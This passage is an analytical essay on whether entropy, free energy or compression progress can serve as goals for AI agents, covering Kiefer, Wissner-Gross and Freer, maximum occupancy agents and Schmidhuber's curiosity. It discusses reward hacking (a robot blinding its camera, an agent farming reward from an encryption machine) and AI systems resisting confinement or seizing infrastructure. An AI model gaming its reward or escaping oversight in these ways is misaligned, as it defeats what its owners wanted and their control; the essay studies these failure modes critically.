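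Another footnote makes the hardware requirement look even weaker. Kiefer says the argument would survive if our universe were itself a computer simulation, because living things and simulations within that universe would still differ. But the thermal noise in our brains would then be the output of a program, and we would still have motives. A digital computer that simulated heat and matter in enough detail could therefore contain agents with real desires.

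### The universe as an agent

To connect the motives of organisms with physics at large, Kiefer suggests treating the whole universe as an agent. Its prior gives the same probability to each of its N possible states, and Q is the distribution over the states it might be in now. Its variational free energy is

F = Σ Q(s) ln [Q(s)/(1/N)] = ln N − H(Q),

so it falls exactly when the entropy H(Q) rises. With only four states, F drops from 1.39 nats, when the state is certain, to zero, when all four are equally likely.

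The algebra is correct, but it would also count a drop of ink in an isolated tank as an agent. This agent would have nothing outside it to observe. Its prior can't serve as a set of preferences either, because every state has the same surprisal before and after (1.39 nats in the small example), so an agent that ranked outcomes by surprisal would be indifferent between them. H(Q) also rises only in a coarser description that groups many microstates together. Under the ordinary laws of mechanics, the entropy of the exact distribution over microstates never changes in an isolated system.

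From this picture Kiefer concludes that the fundamental "desire" of life is free movement, measured as entropy, and that organisms care about their particular form only incidentally. Kiefer rightly puts "desire" in inverted commas. Verdon and Bayeslord made the same move from what physics makes probable to the "will of the universe". A rabbit running from a fox raises the entropy of its surroundings, but being eaten would raise it too, so the rise in entropy alone doesn't explain why the rabbit runs.

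### Does reward hacking follow?

A cleaning robot that loses points for each mess it sees could learn to switch off its camera. Kiefer argues that such an agent has no possible grounds for doing otherwise, because the score is its only basis for choosing what to do. The smarter it gets, the more ways it will find to raise the score directly.

Rats will also press a lever to stimulate their own brains, as James Olds and Peter Milner found in 1954, and a 1986 case report describes a patient who compulsively stimulated their own brain with an electrode implanted to treat pain. Kiefer discusses human drug use and brain stimulation, and replies that such behaviour in people is a pathology, not the rule. Living things can revise the system that controls them. People change their habits and take up meditation, and participants in one experiment lastingly reduced a fear response. A digital agent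 could in theory rewrite its own controller, but it would use its current reward function to decide whether to do so, and that function gives it no reason to change how the function is interpreted.

The reply describes people fairly well, but people usually have reasons for revising themselves, and those reasons come from what they already want. Kiefer raises this objection and answers that free energy contains an entropy term as well as a goal term, so motivation must involve more than pursuing goals. But programmers can add an entropy term to a digital agent's reward, and often do. If the added term doesn't count because the agent is digital, then the explanation of reward hacking depends on the conclusion it was supposed to support.

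Random variation by itself doesn't stop an agent from hacking its reward. Suppose a heat-driven cleaning robot scores 2 points more for switching off its camera than for cleaning, and chooses each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its score. It switches off the camera 88 per cent of the time. Doubling the temperature reduces this to 73 per cent, and no amount of heat brings it below half. The robot hacks its reward because the score differs from what its owner wanted, and that difference is the same on any hardware.

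Revising one's controller can also make things worse. An addict's brain has changed in response to the drug, and that change makes it hard to stop.

*Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026) offers a bolder version of the idea, in which simulated units compete for energy and nobody gives them a reward. Without a reward function there is nothing to hack, and no gap between what the designer measured and what the designer meant. The paper admits that this leaves people with only indirect control. A system with no reward function can still do harm, as bindweed does when it smothers garden plants. The hope is that harmful behaviour will be "energetically unsustainable", but some harmful acts, such as arson, take very little energy.

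### Openness and moral agency

In the last part of the paper, Kiefer proposes that an agent has the makings of virtue if the top level of its controller keeps some uncertainty about what should happen. Aristotle's virtuous person isn't dominated by any one passion, Kant's moral agent acts on principle instead of inclination, and Buddhist teachers warn against attachment. On this reading, the person in each case has reached a balanced, high-entropy state in which no passing impulse determines what happens.

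Openness does not favour helping people over harming them, although it has some appeal because people who can't reconsider anything are often dangerous. If an agent can help someone, ignore them or harm them, entropy is highest, at 1.10 nats, when each option has a probability of one third. As with Fadli's ethical entropy, an agent that nearly always helps scores the same as one that nearly always harms. Getting the helpful agent rather than the harmful one requires a constraint in favour of helping, which most people would call the agent's morality. Such a constraint makes an agent less open, just as a nurse who could not bring herself to torture a patient is less open than one who could.

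The appeal to G. E. Moore involves a small equivocation on the word "open". Moore argued that however fully someone describes a thing, it remains an open question whether the thing is good. Kiefer observes that entropy measures what a description leaves open, and thinks this makes it a suitable basis for value. But entropy measures uncertainty about facts. For someone who knew every fact, the entropy would be zero, and Moore's question would still be open.

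Kiefer acknowledges that deep alignment would bring little concrete agreement. On this account, plankton are deeply aligned with humans. Agreement on specific matters would depend on similar scales of agency, culture and learning, much as it does between people. The paper also advises great caution about creating complex artificial life.

### The functionalist objection

Functionalists hold that a state is a desire because of what it does. A desire for tea is whatever state leads someone who believes there is tea in the kitchen to go there, feel let down if the tin is empty, and so on. On this view, a digital machine with a state that does all this has the desire, whether or not heat drives its hardware.

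Kiefer's 2020 paper makes the objection harder to dismiss, because it uses functionalism to argue from matching equations to identity. It follows the philosopher David Lewis, who argued that if brain states play the roles that define mental states, they are those mental states. This is a good argument that a thermodynamic system could have beliefs and desires, but it can't show that only such systems have them, since anything else that played the roles would also qualify. The 2025 paper accordingly moves away from functionalism about finely graded beliefs.

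Most of the recent debate about hardware concerns consciousness, which Kiefer sets aside, but many of the arguments also apply to values. In one old thought experiment, surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with silicon parts that respond in exactly the same way. The person's behaviour never changes, so it seems odd to suppose that the mind disappears along the way. Seth collects several replies. The philosopher Ned Block objects that the argument assumes its conclusion. Others doubt that the parts could exist. Nitric oxide, which neurons use as a signal, passes straight through cell membranes, so a silicon neuron would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places. Some nerve impulses also seem to protect the cell from harmful by-products of its metabolism. These are good reasons to doubt that anyone will build an exact silicon copy of a brain, but they leave open whether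 a machine of a quite different design could want things.

Kleiner offers a proof meant to show that functionalism counts against digital minds. If an experience were a program, he argues, anything that had the experience would have to be able to run the basic instructions the program is built from. Some conscious animals can't do that, so the experience isn't a program. The same reasoning would imply that addition isn't a program, because a mechanical adding machine can't run a processor's instructions, yet addition is easy to program. Kleiner could answer that the adding machine and the processor reach the same sum by different computations. A functionalist would then say that what matters is what the two have in common. Kleiner also leaves open whether a digital machine could carry out a mortal computation.

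The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes two options in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* (2026). Either computers can't match some important ability of conscious animals, or they can match them all and still lack consciousness because of what they are made of. Someone who takes the first option has to name the ability and show that computers can't achieve it. The second option separates consciousness from everything that seems to make it important in a mind. It is also hard to reconcile with the likelihood that intelligent aliens have evolved in many different materials.

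If thermal noise gives an agent abilities that no digital machine can match, researchers should be able to detect them in experiments. If it doesn't, the argument that only heat-driven hardware can have values implies that two agents could learn, plan, regret and make sacrifices in the same way, even though only one of them valued anything.

Those who think hardware matters have answers to this. *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025) summarises Block's view that consciousness may require the biological processes underneath the brain's computations, and that theories about computation have neglected this possibility. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes a compromise proposed by Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru. They think consciousness may require a biological style of computing, in which the levels can't be separated and energy use shapes the processing, but they allow that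 other materials might support it. This is close to Kiefer's position, and part of it is measurable. Seth describes ways to test whether knowing a system's small-scale details helps to predict its large-scale behaviour. It may help in brains, but it doesn't in a working computer, because engineers design it that way.

Other sympathetic critics want the view stated more exactly. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, doubts that most of the properties Seth lists are unique to living things. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes the turn to biology but thinks that tying it to an ambitious theory of the brain as a predictor was probably a mistake. Kiefer's argument relies on a theory of that kind. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) asks which observations should differ if biology matters.

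### What a digital agent will pursue

The argument's claim about free energy is true if a machine's physical states sample the distribution it represents, at the right temperature and with the right energies. The machine's thermodynamic free energy is then kT times its variational free energy, and it reasons by relaxing towards equilibrium. Some analogue devices can meet this condition, but it's an open question whether any part of a brain does.

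Whether valuing requires heat-driven hardware depends partly on what people decide to count as valuing. The answer affects whether anyone could wrong a machine by thwarting it, and whether we should be glad if machines outlived us. Kiefer thinks it would be a disaster for life if machines that felt and valued nothing took over, and people can share that worry without accepting the physics.

Whether a digital agent can have values matters much less to someone who has to predict what it will do. A chess program takes an undefended queen whether or not it wants to win. If a company puts a digital agent in charge of buying electricity and the agent learns to create shortages that raise profits, the shortages hurt customers just as much if the agent has no motives of its own.

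Engineers could test one of Kiefer's claims, that good behaviour in digital systems can't be trusted to carry over to new situations, because no coherent agent lies behind it. They could train the same small network for a digital chip and for a thermodynamic one, using the same flawed reward, and then change the environment. If the thermodynamic version exploited the flaw less often, even when the digital version's choices were equally noisy, heat would be having an effect that a seeded random number generator can't reproduce.

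## Causal entropic forces as a source of goals

Kiefer's argument for deep alignment requires special hardware, in which random physical fluctuations carry out an agent's thinking. Another proposal makes entropy the objective, which an ordinary computer can pursue. *Causal Entropic Forces* (2013), by the physicist and computer scientist Alex Wissner-Gross and the mathematician Cameron Freer, described a force that pushes a system towards whatever position leaves it the widest variety of futures. In their simulations, the force balanced a pole, knocked a disc out of a tube and made two discs pull a string together, although nobody had programmed any of these as a goal. Wissner-Gross later suggested that intelligence grows out of a drive to control the future.

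### Path entropy and its force

Physicists already had a theory of entropic forces. A stretched rubber band pulls back mainly because its long molecules can coil up in far more ways than they can lie straight. The force is F = T ∇S, where ∇S is the rate at which the thermodynamic entropy S rises with a small movement, and T is the temperature on a thermometer. Wissner-Gross and Freer put the entropy of the future in place of the entropy of the present. The causal path entropy of a state x, up to a time horizon τ, is

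S_c(x, τ) = −k Σ P(path | x) ln P(path | x),

where the sum covers every path that the system might take from x in the time τ. (They write it as an integral, because their paths are continuous.) The causal entropic force is

F = T_c ∇S_c.

It pushes the system towards nearby states with more varied futures, and T_c, the "causal path temperature", sets how hard it pushes.

In a corridor of five cells, the horizon determines how far the force pushes a walker from the ends. At each step, the walker stays put or moves to a neighbouring cell, with equal probability for each available option. It has two options in an end cell and three anywhere else. With a horizon of one step, the path entropy (leaving out k) is 0.69 nats in an end cell and 1.10 nats everywhere else, so the force pushes the walker out of an end cell but no further. With a horizon of two steps, the path entropy is 1.59 nats in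 an end cell, 2.06 in the next cell and 2.20 in the middle, so the force pushes the walker all the way to the centre.

The force is zero if the time horizon is zero or if the system behaves the same way everywhere. It is also zero if nothing random ever happens, because each state then has only one future.

To calculate the force, a program has to sample possible future paths. In the simulations, heat gives the moving parts random kicks. The program averages the directions of the possible first kicks, giving more weight to those that lead to more varied paths, and applies the force in that average direction.

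### Four simulations

| Simulation | What the researchers built in | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Particle in a box | walls, and a force that can push the particle in any direction | the particle moved to the centre |
| Cart and pole | a force on the cart only, and a pole that starts out hanging down | the cart swung the pole up and kept it upright |
| Tool use | a force on a large disc, a small disc outside a tube, and another small disc inside it; the tube is too narrow for the large disc | the large disc knocked the first small disc into the tube, which drove the other one out, and then pushed the freed disc around |
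| Cooperation | separate forces on two discs in separate compartments, each with one handle of a shared string; weights and friction that make pulling together far more effective | the discs lined up, pushed down both handles at once and brought a third disc within reach |

Wissner-Gross and Freer modelled the last two on tests that psychologists give to chimpanzees, crows, rooks and elephants. They believed no simple physical process had passed such tests before. But the program could calculate how the discs and the tube would behave, whereas a crow has to find out what a stick can do.

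The results also depend on how "Causal Entropic Forces" counts paths. The path entropy covers every disc in the simulation, including those that the force doesn't push. A disc stuck in a tube has few possible paths, so freeing it raises the total. If only the large disc's own paths were counted, freeing the other disc would have added almost nothing. The simulations also needed a large enough T_c and a long enough horizon. For the pole, the horizon had to be longer than the time it takes to swing through a semicircle.

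In *Comment*, Kappen (2013) raised a more basic problem. If the random kicks are equally strong everywhere, each step adds the same amount of entropy wherever the system is, so the path entropy is the same for every starting point and the force is zero. This objection does not apply to the corridor, because the walker has fewer options at the ends. Walls that absorbed the particle would also make the entropy depend on the starting point, but the walls in the paper are elastic, and Kappen argued that bouncing off them leaves the entropy unchanged. He allowed that the force could exist if the program observed only part of the system's state. That might explain the tool and the string but not, he thought, the box or the pole. If he is right, some detail that the equations leave out produces the behaviour in those two simulations.

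### Imagined futures and real heat

The causal path temperature, T_c, is a free parameter that the programmer raises until the force is strong enough, not a temperature in the ordinary sense. The heat bath in the simulation has a separate temperature. Wissner-Gross and Freer found that the pole swings up only if kT_c exceeds the energy needed to lift it. For a one-metre, one-kilogram pole that energy is 9.8 joules, so T_c has to be above 7 × 10²³ kelvin, compared with about 1.5 × 10⁷ kelvin at the centre of the Sun.

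Path entropy is likewise a Shannon entropy multiplied by k, calculated over the system's possible future paths with probabilities taken from a model. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014), which applies the idea to groups of animals, describes the causal entropic principle as "an assertion about our knowledge" of where a system will go. Someone with a better forecast would assign the same pole a different path entropy.

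This force doesn't act on ordinary matter. A gas molecule wanders all over its box and doesn't tend to settle at the centre. A real pole with nobody holding it falls over, swings for a while and comes to rest hanging down. The fall turns 9.8 joules into heat, which at room temperature raises the entropy of the surroundings by about 0.03 joules per kelvin. The second law therefore favours the hanging pole, while the path entropy is higher for the upright one because a small push can send it either way. A motor has to do work to hold the pole upright. The second law permits this, since the motor gives off heat, but it doesn't supply the motor or the program that runs it.

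Ordinary entropic forces can produce order without any forecasting, as they do when hard spheres crystallise. Andrecut (2025), in *Entropically Driven Agents*, simulated agents that wander at random on a grid and stop when they touch two others. They form long chains, which connect one side of the grid to the other once the agents fill about 46 per cent of it. Stationary agents placed at random need to fill about 59 per cent. Andrecut attributes the clustering to an entropic force, though the stopping rule obviously causes much of it. Either way, these agents react only to their neighbours, whereas Wissner-Gross's particle moves to the centre because a program has forecast its possible paths.

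### Control before intelligence

In *An equation for intelligence*, a TEDx talk from November 2013, Wissner-Gross presented F = T ∇S as the closest thing he had seen to an E = mc² for intelligence. He said that people who fear machines will become intelligent and then try to take over the world may have the order backwards. He proposed that "the urge to take control of all possible futures" is more fundamental than intelligence, and that general intelligence may emerge from this "control grabbing", though he hedged the claim with "maybe" and "may, in fact".

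The video he showed during the talk shifts from one sense of "entropy" to another. It begins with cosmologists' suggestion that universes producing more entropy are friendlier to intelligent life, and raises the possibility that intelligence emerges directly from entropy production. It then describes Entropica, the program behind the simulations, as maximising long-term entropy production. But the cosmologists meant thermodynamic entropy, which stars produce by shining, while Entropica maximises path entropy. A cart that burned fuel in a bonfire would produce more thermodynamic entropy without gaining any new way to move its pole. Results about universes therefore don't support a claim about Entropica without a principle connecting the two kinds of entropy.

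The simulations also don't support the reversed order, in which the drive comes before intelligence. To calculate the force, a program must already predict what the discs or the pole will do, far enough ahead to matter, and prediction is a large part of what people mean by intelligence. "Control" is also too strong a word, because path entropy measures how varied the possible futures are, whether or not the agent can choose among them.

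Earlier that year, in io9's *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics*, Wissner-Gross had used Go as an illustration. He said the best programs choose the move that preserves "the greatest fraction of possible wins". But a program that counts wins has winning as its goal. Suppose that one move leaves 100 equally likely continuations, of which 30 are wins, and another leaves 10, of which 9 are wins. The Go program would choose the second move, which has a 90 per cent chance of winning. A maximiser of path entropy would choose the first, because its path entropy is 4.6 nats against 2.3 for the second, and would probably lose.

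### The argument in the press

The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, both then at New York University, attacked the paper and its publicity in a New Yorker article, *A Grand Unified Theory of Everything* (2013). They called the physics "make-believe", because no law of nature makes an unaided cart balance a pole. They said the force might still be useful in AI, but saw very little evidence of this beyond a few toy problems, which they thought Wissner-Gross had handpicked. They also gave counterexamples. An ape offered grapes or cucumber takes the grapes and doesn't wait to keep its options open, and people who marry deliberately give up options without being unintelligent. Marcus and Davis said the theory can be made to fit such cases only with a new story each time about what counts as an option.

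The science writer Philip Ball had been more favourable. In an article for BBC Future, Ball (2013) explained the work with interest, but noted that the particles had no real reason to obey the force and that the researchers "just imposed that property". After the New Yorker piece, Ball (2013) defended the paper in *Stuck in the middle again*, arguing that physicists often ask what would happen if a system followed an invented rule, and that they learn from this which features of a phenomenon are essential. Davis replied that physicists may like a short equation that produces something resembling intelligence, while psychologists and AI researchers want theories that explain or compute more than existing ones do.

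Ball and Davis were both right about the paper. It is a legitimate "what if", but it established little about AI. Ball also conceded that he might have spoken too hastily, after watching the promotional video for Entropica, by then also the name of Wissner-Gross's start-up. He found the video over the top, and wondered whether the program had really made money on shares or had only done well in a simple simulation, and what the tool-use result could offer agriculture. The share trading was simulated, since the narration in the TEDx talk describes a "simulated range traded stock". The price of such a stock moves between limits, so buying low and selling high is bound to work.

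### When finishing the job closes off options

In his talk, Wissner-Gross partly addressed the examples of the grapes and the marriage when he explained how his theory accounts for the pursuit of goals. He compared a goal to a tunnel, where a traveller can go almost nowhere but can reach many places from the far end. Similarly, an investor who ties up money for a few years has less freedom now and more later.

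Suppose a robot is carrying a parcel for number 3 on a street of eight houses. While the robot holds the parcel, the parcel could end up at any of the eight, which adds up to 2.08 nats of path entropy. Once the robot hands it over, that falls to zero, so with a short horizon the force keeps the robot from delivering anything. If the horizon is long enough to include the trip back to the depot, where more parcels are waiting, delivery leads to more possible futures, and the force pushes the robot to deliver. But the robot can get back to the depot just as well after leaving the parcel at number 7, and if number 7 is closer, the force favors leaving it there. The longer horizon explains why the robot gets rid of the parcel, but gives it no reason to prefer the right house.

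The owner could fix this by telling the program to count only futures in which number 3 gets its parcel. The robot would then do its job and keep its remaining options open, which might help it cope well with a blocked road. But its goal would come from the owner's instruction.

### Occupying as many paths as possible

Researchers in Barcelona have made a more careful theory out of a similar idea. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, set out the maximum occupancy principle, the theory in Kiefer's comparison that rewards agents only for varied actions and outcomes. Food and other rewards are only means of keeping going. The value of a state s is

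V(s) = E Σ γᵗ [α H(action at step t) + β H(next state at step t)],

where E is the average over the agent's possible futures, H is Shannon entropy, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. The weights α and β set how much the agent cares about varied actions and about varied results. Wissner-Gross and Freer's entropy describes random kicks from outside, while the α term here describes the agent's own choices.

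The formula shows how strongly such an agent avoids death. If an agent cares only about varied actions (α = 1, β = 0), with γ = 0.9 and five moves available at every step, staying alive for ever is worth ln 5/(1 − 0.9), or 16.1 nats. Death is worth zero, because a dead agent can only stay where it is. The best policy chooses each move with a probability proportional to exp(γV), where V is the value of the state the move leads to. If one of the five moves is fatal and the others are safe, the agent makes the fatal move about once in eight million times.

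In the experiments, this gives lively behaviour:

- In a building with four rooms and food in each, the agent visited every room, but went straight to the food when its energy was low. An agent rewarded for food mostly stayed near one source, and a random walker soon starved.
- A simulated mouse drew a cat around an obstacle to reach the food behind it, going clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often. A mouse rewarded for staying alive went clockwise up to 90 per cent of the time.
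- A cart kept its pole swinging from side to side, within the 36 degrees that the rules allowed.
- A four-legged robot with no reward for movement learned to walk, and sometimes jumped and spun.

Wissner-Gross's cart holds its pole upright, while this one makes it swing about. Both objectives favour an open future, so the instruction "keep your options open" is too vague to predict what a machine will do, even in a system this simple.

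In another experiment, the agent could open or close a fence that confined its pet. With β = 0 the fence was open about half the time, and with β = 1 it was nearly always open. The pet moved at random, so letting it out made the future more varied, which was the agent's only goal. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a basic form of altruism, but if the pet had wanted to get out and then lie still, the agent would have gained very little by opening the fence.

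*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) extended the principle to agents that can't see everything. Its agent lived on a five-by-five grid with food sources in opposite corners, and could tell whether a source was full only by going there. It travelled between the corners 13.3 times per thousand steps. When an active-inference agent's randomness was set to give it a similar lifespan, and its only strong preference was to avoid running out of energy, it made the trip 3.8 times per thousand steps. With less randomness, the active-inference agent lived longer but settled beside one food source.

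Mylonas and Moreno-Bote point out that their agent needs no prior preferences and that they tuned nothing to get this behaviour. But the designer still makes an important choice about what counts as an action. If the dead agent in the earlier example kept five buttons that no longer did anything, it could press them at random for ever and score 16.1 nats, so the agent would have no reason to stay alive. Similarly, when Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues scored action entropy relative to the number of actions available, the agent became a random walker that ignored fatal states. Marcus and Davis's complaint about what counts as an option therefore applies to this theory too, though here the designer has to write down the answer before the experiment begins.

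### Installing the drive and acquiring it

An engineer who wants a robot to stay on its feet, avoid dead ends and explore can use entropy over future paths as an objective. The four-legged robot shows that this works for a fairly complicated body. In all these experiments, though, a researcher wrote the objective into the program, so the results don't show that a machine built for another purpose would develop the same objective.

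Wissner-Gross has suggested two ways that might happen, one of which is natural selection. He and Freer imagine agents "competing to consume future histories", where the agents that keep more futures open cope better with change. This is plausible for animals in unpredictable surroundings, but selection favors leaving offspring even when doing so ends all of an animal's options, as when a salmon dies after spawning. Developers mostly select AI systems for finishing tasks.

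Wissner-Gross told io9 that an AI that keeps rewriting itself might settle on maximising its future possibilities. But a delivery robot would judge any rewrite by its present goal of delivering parcels. If it foresaw that the new version would leave parcels at the wrong houses, it would have a reason to reject the change.

A delivery robot might keep its battery charged and its route flexible because that helps it make deliveries. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, discusses maximising future choice under the heading of unintended instrumental actions, and argues that these are actions rather than drives or goals. The distinction affects when we should expect a confined machine to try to escape. Wissner-Gross predicted that AIs "may be fundamentally antithetical to being boxed", which is likely for a machine that maximises path entropy, if its model includes the world outside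 the box. Hibbard's example is a chess machine that dismantles people's infrastructure to build itself more circuits. That machine would also try to get out, but only to play better chess, and it would stay inside if leaving made it play worse.

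## Compression and curiosity as goals for an AI

An agent that maximises path entropy has no preference about what its many futures contain, whereas a curious agent looks for things it can learn from. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, has designed curious agents since 1990 and measures what they seek in bits. Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, has argued since 2023 that an AI that wanted to understand the universe would keep humanity because people are interesting. Both ideas depend on what makes something interesting. Schmidhuber bases his answer on how briefly an observer can describe it.

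### Description length and Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints x and then stops. A string of a million ones has low complexity, because a program of a few hundred bits can print it in a loop. A record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program can do much better than contain the whole list. The first million binary digits of π have low complexity because a short program can calculate them, even though the frequencies of their patterns resemble those of coin tosses.

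Shannon entropy is a property of a distribution, whereas Kolmogorov complexity is a property of an individual string. Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014) explain in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* that if a computer can calculate the probabilities in a distribution, the Kolmogorov complexity of a string drawn from it tends towards the distribution's entropy. They add that no general method can calculate Kolmogorov complexity, though an ordinary file-compression program gives an upper limit.

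A learner that can't find the shortest program can still look for a shorter description than the one it has. Such a description usually consists of a model and whatever the model leaves unexplained, and its description length is the total number of bits in both. For example, if a coin lands heads nine times in ten, a learner that assumes the coin is fair needs 10,000 bits to store a record of 10,000 tosses. Once it models the coin correctly, the tosses take about 4,690 bits and the model perhaps 10, so the description length falls to about 4,700 bits.

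### Schmidhuber's compression progress

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, proposes rewarding an agent for savings of this kind. The agent stores everything it observes, and a learning program keeps looking for shorter ways to encode the record. If h is the history so far and C(p, h) is the number of bits that a compressor p needs for it, the reward for replacing an old compressor with a new one is

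r = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h).

Both compressors must encode the same history. The learner with the biased coin earns 5,300 bits once and almost nothing afterwards, because further tosses follow a rule it has already learned.

In Schmidhuber's view, this drive motivates science, art and humour. Newton's law of gravity is a short piece of code that greatly shortens the record of falling apples and other objects, and Einstein's theory shortens it further by explaining the cases that Newton's gets wrong. A listener will choose a song with a pattern they don't know yet but can learn quickly. A song they have just heard ten times in a row is too predictable, and one with a wholly unfamiliar rhythm and harmony sounds like noise. A comedian points out an unnoticed likeness between familiar ideas, which lets the audience describe them together in fewer bits than separately. Schmidhuber also recalls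 that when he was learning to juggle three balls, he saw an "idiotic grin" on his face in the mirror whenever he improved.

Schmidhuber's theory is a plausible account of one pleasure that art gives, though most of the evidence is anecdotal. He proposes experiments to test whether people enjoy a task most when their predictions are improving fastest. He doesn't try to explain pleasures that have other sources, such as loving a song because it recalls a first kiss, which he counts as external rewards.

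*Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) mostly treats curiosity as a means. It says that many systems really exist to solve problems set by someone else, and that designers should build in curiosity because it saves computation when other rewards are rare. It openly ignores the possibility that curiosity might "kill the cat". Schmidhuber (2007), in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention*, is less guarded and postulates that intelligent agents "function or should function" on these principles. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, recalls that Schmidhuber went further at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference about the future of AI, and proposed the gain in compression as the best and most moral goal for an AI. The 2008 paper contains no such moral claim, but the proposal is worth testing whether or not Schmidhuber made it.

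### The noisy television

In 1990, Schmidhuber rewarded his first curious agents for prediction errors. He had assumed a large error meant there was something to learn, but it can also mean the agent is looking at noise. An agent that seeks errors could watch television static forever, because it will never learn to predict the next frame. In 1991, Schmidhuber therefore began to reward improvements in prediction instead.

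Rewarding prediction errors can still work well where there is little noise. Burda, Edwards and colleagues tested this in 54 simulated environments, most of them Atari games (*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, 2018). The agents never saw the score. Their only reward was the surprisal of each new observation, given the last observation and the action taken, which is roughly the opposite of what Berseth and colleagues' surprise minimisers received. The agents outscored random play in 70 or 75 per cent of the Atari games, depending on how they summarised the screen. In Super Mario Bros., one agent discovered 11 levels. When curious agents controlled both sides in Pong, the rallies became so long that the software running the game broke down.

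The agents also learned to avoid dying, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers arrange games so that novelty leads players towards success. So the results are partly evidence about how games are designed. In a few games, the curious agents did worse than random play.

One experiment tested the television problem directly in a maze of nine rooms with a reward only at the far end. Agents that received only this reward never found it. Agents that also received a curiosity reward usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agents an action that changed the channel at random. This drastically slowed learning, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

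Later methods try to separate ignorance from noise. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) lists four causes of prediction error: too little data, randomness, a model that lacks the necessary information or flexibility, and training that fails to find the best model. Only a lack of data gives the agent a reason to explore. The method therefore trains the agent to predict the output of a fixed network with random weights, which adds no noise of its own. It explores well, but *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) reports that seemingly small implementation choices can matter a great deal.

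*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) returns to rewarding improvement in prediction. One network predicts the next observation, and another estimates how large the first network's error would have been before its latest update. The agent's reward is the estimated old error minus the new one, both on a logarithmic scale. When the agent faces static, the two errors are about equal, so it earns almost no reward by staying. The agent explored more than agents using competing methods in a three-dimensional maze with noise. Hou and colleagues still call robust exploration with noise an open problem.

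Compression progress also gives no reward for static, because no new compressor makes the record of it any shorter. To exploit this reward, an agent would need a screen whose pictures look like static until the agent learns a secret that lets it compress them.

### The encrypted stream

Speaking from the audience in 2009, Yudkowsky described a machine that chooses a secret key at random, uses it to encrypt a long, regular string, shows the agent the encrypted string, and later reveals the key.

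Suppose the string is a million ones and the key has 256 bits. A good cipher makes the encrypted stream look like coin tosses to anyone without the key, and trying all possible keys would take about 10⁷⁷ attempts, so the agent has to store the stream in full. The key also looks random, so when it arrives the history has a description length of 1,000,256 bits. The agent then discovers that the stream decrypts to a million ones. If its compressor already contains the cipher, it needs only the 256 bits of the key and perhaps 100 more to describe the rest. Its reward is 1,000,256 − 356, or 999,900 bits.

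The agent can repeat this for as long as it has electricity. Schmidhuber estimates that a human brain could store a lifetime of sensory input at about 100,000 bits a second for 3 billion seconds, or 3 × 10¹⁴ bits. A machine that revealed one key a second would earn the agent that many bits of reward in under ten years. A thousand such machines would take less than four days, and the agent could hardly earn as much by discovering a new law of physics.

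The stream's Kolmogorov complexity was low from the start, because a program containing the cipher, the key and the instruction to encrypt a million ones might take 5,000 bits. Revealing the key left the stream unchanged but let the agent shorten its description from a million bits towards 5,000, and the agent was rewarded for that reduction. Compression progress therefore measures how much of its ignorance a learner loses, and an agent can raise it by first arranging to be ignorant. A learner with unlimited computing power would have found the key at once and earned almost nothing when it was revealed.

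None of this contradicts Schmidhuber's definition, which makes interest relative to an observer with limited powers. His latest account, Herrmann and Schmidhuber's *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026), fits the example even better because it gives special importance to new objects that allow shorter descriptions of what the agent has already stored. The key is an extreme case, since its 256 random bits have no pattern of their own but explain a million others.

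Herrmann and Schmidhuber analyse learning with time-bounded complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a string within a given number of steps. They think it reasonable to assume that a well-calibrated learner stays near this limit. Encrypted data are an exception. A program that contains the key prints the stream quickly, so the time-bounded complexity is low too, but no practical learner could find that program without help.

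Schmidhuber was right that science and art raise the reward. Yudkowsky argued more broadly that someone who proposes a goal tends to think of desirable ways to achieve it, while a powerful optimiser will look for whatever achieves it most. The encryption machine produces more reward than science does, and there is no reason to think it's the worst possibility.

### Repairs and what they assume

One possible fix is to penalize the agent for computation. Schmidhuber suggests adding the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so that halving the time counts as much as shortening the program by one bit. If decrypting the stream takes a hundred times as many steps as copying it out, the penalty is log₂ 100, or about 7 bits, which is tiny compared with a reward of nearly a million. A larger penalty might cancel the reward from the machine, but it would discourage real science even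 more, because decryption takes far fewer resources than running a particle accelerator. The fix assumes that computation is scarce and doesn't show which discoveries are worth the resources they take.

A designer might instead refuse to reward patterns in data that the agent made itself. That rule would also deny reward to scientists, who make their own data when they run experiments, and to artists, who create the patterns they enjoy and whom Schmidhuber wants his theory to cover. The agent could evade the rule by paying someone else to run the encryption machine. To ban encryption machines but allow colliders and symphonies, the designer would have to make a value judgement about which self-made patterns are worth having.

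The designer could also score the agent on a fixed archive, such as a century of weather records, so that data from the machine wouldn't count. This limits the total reward to the number of bits in the archive, and the agent has no incentive to continue once it can't compress the archive further. It also assumes that whoever chose the archive knew what was worth understanding.

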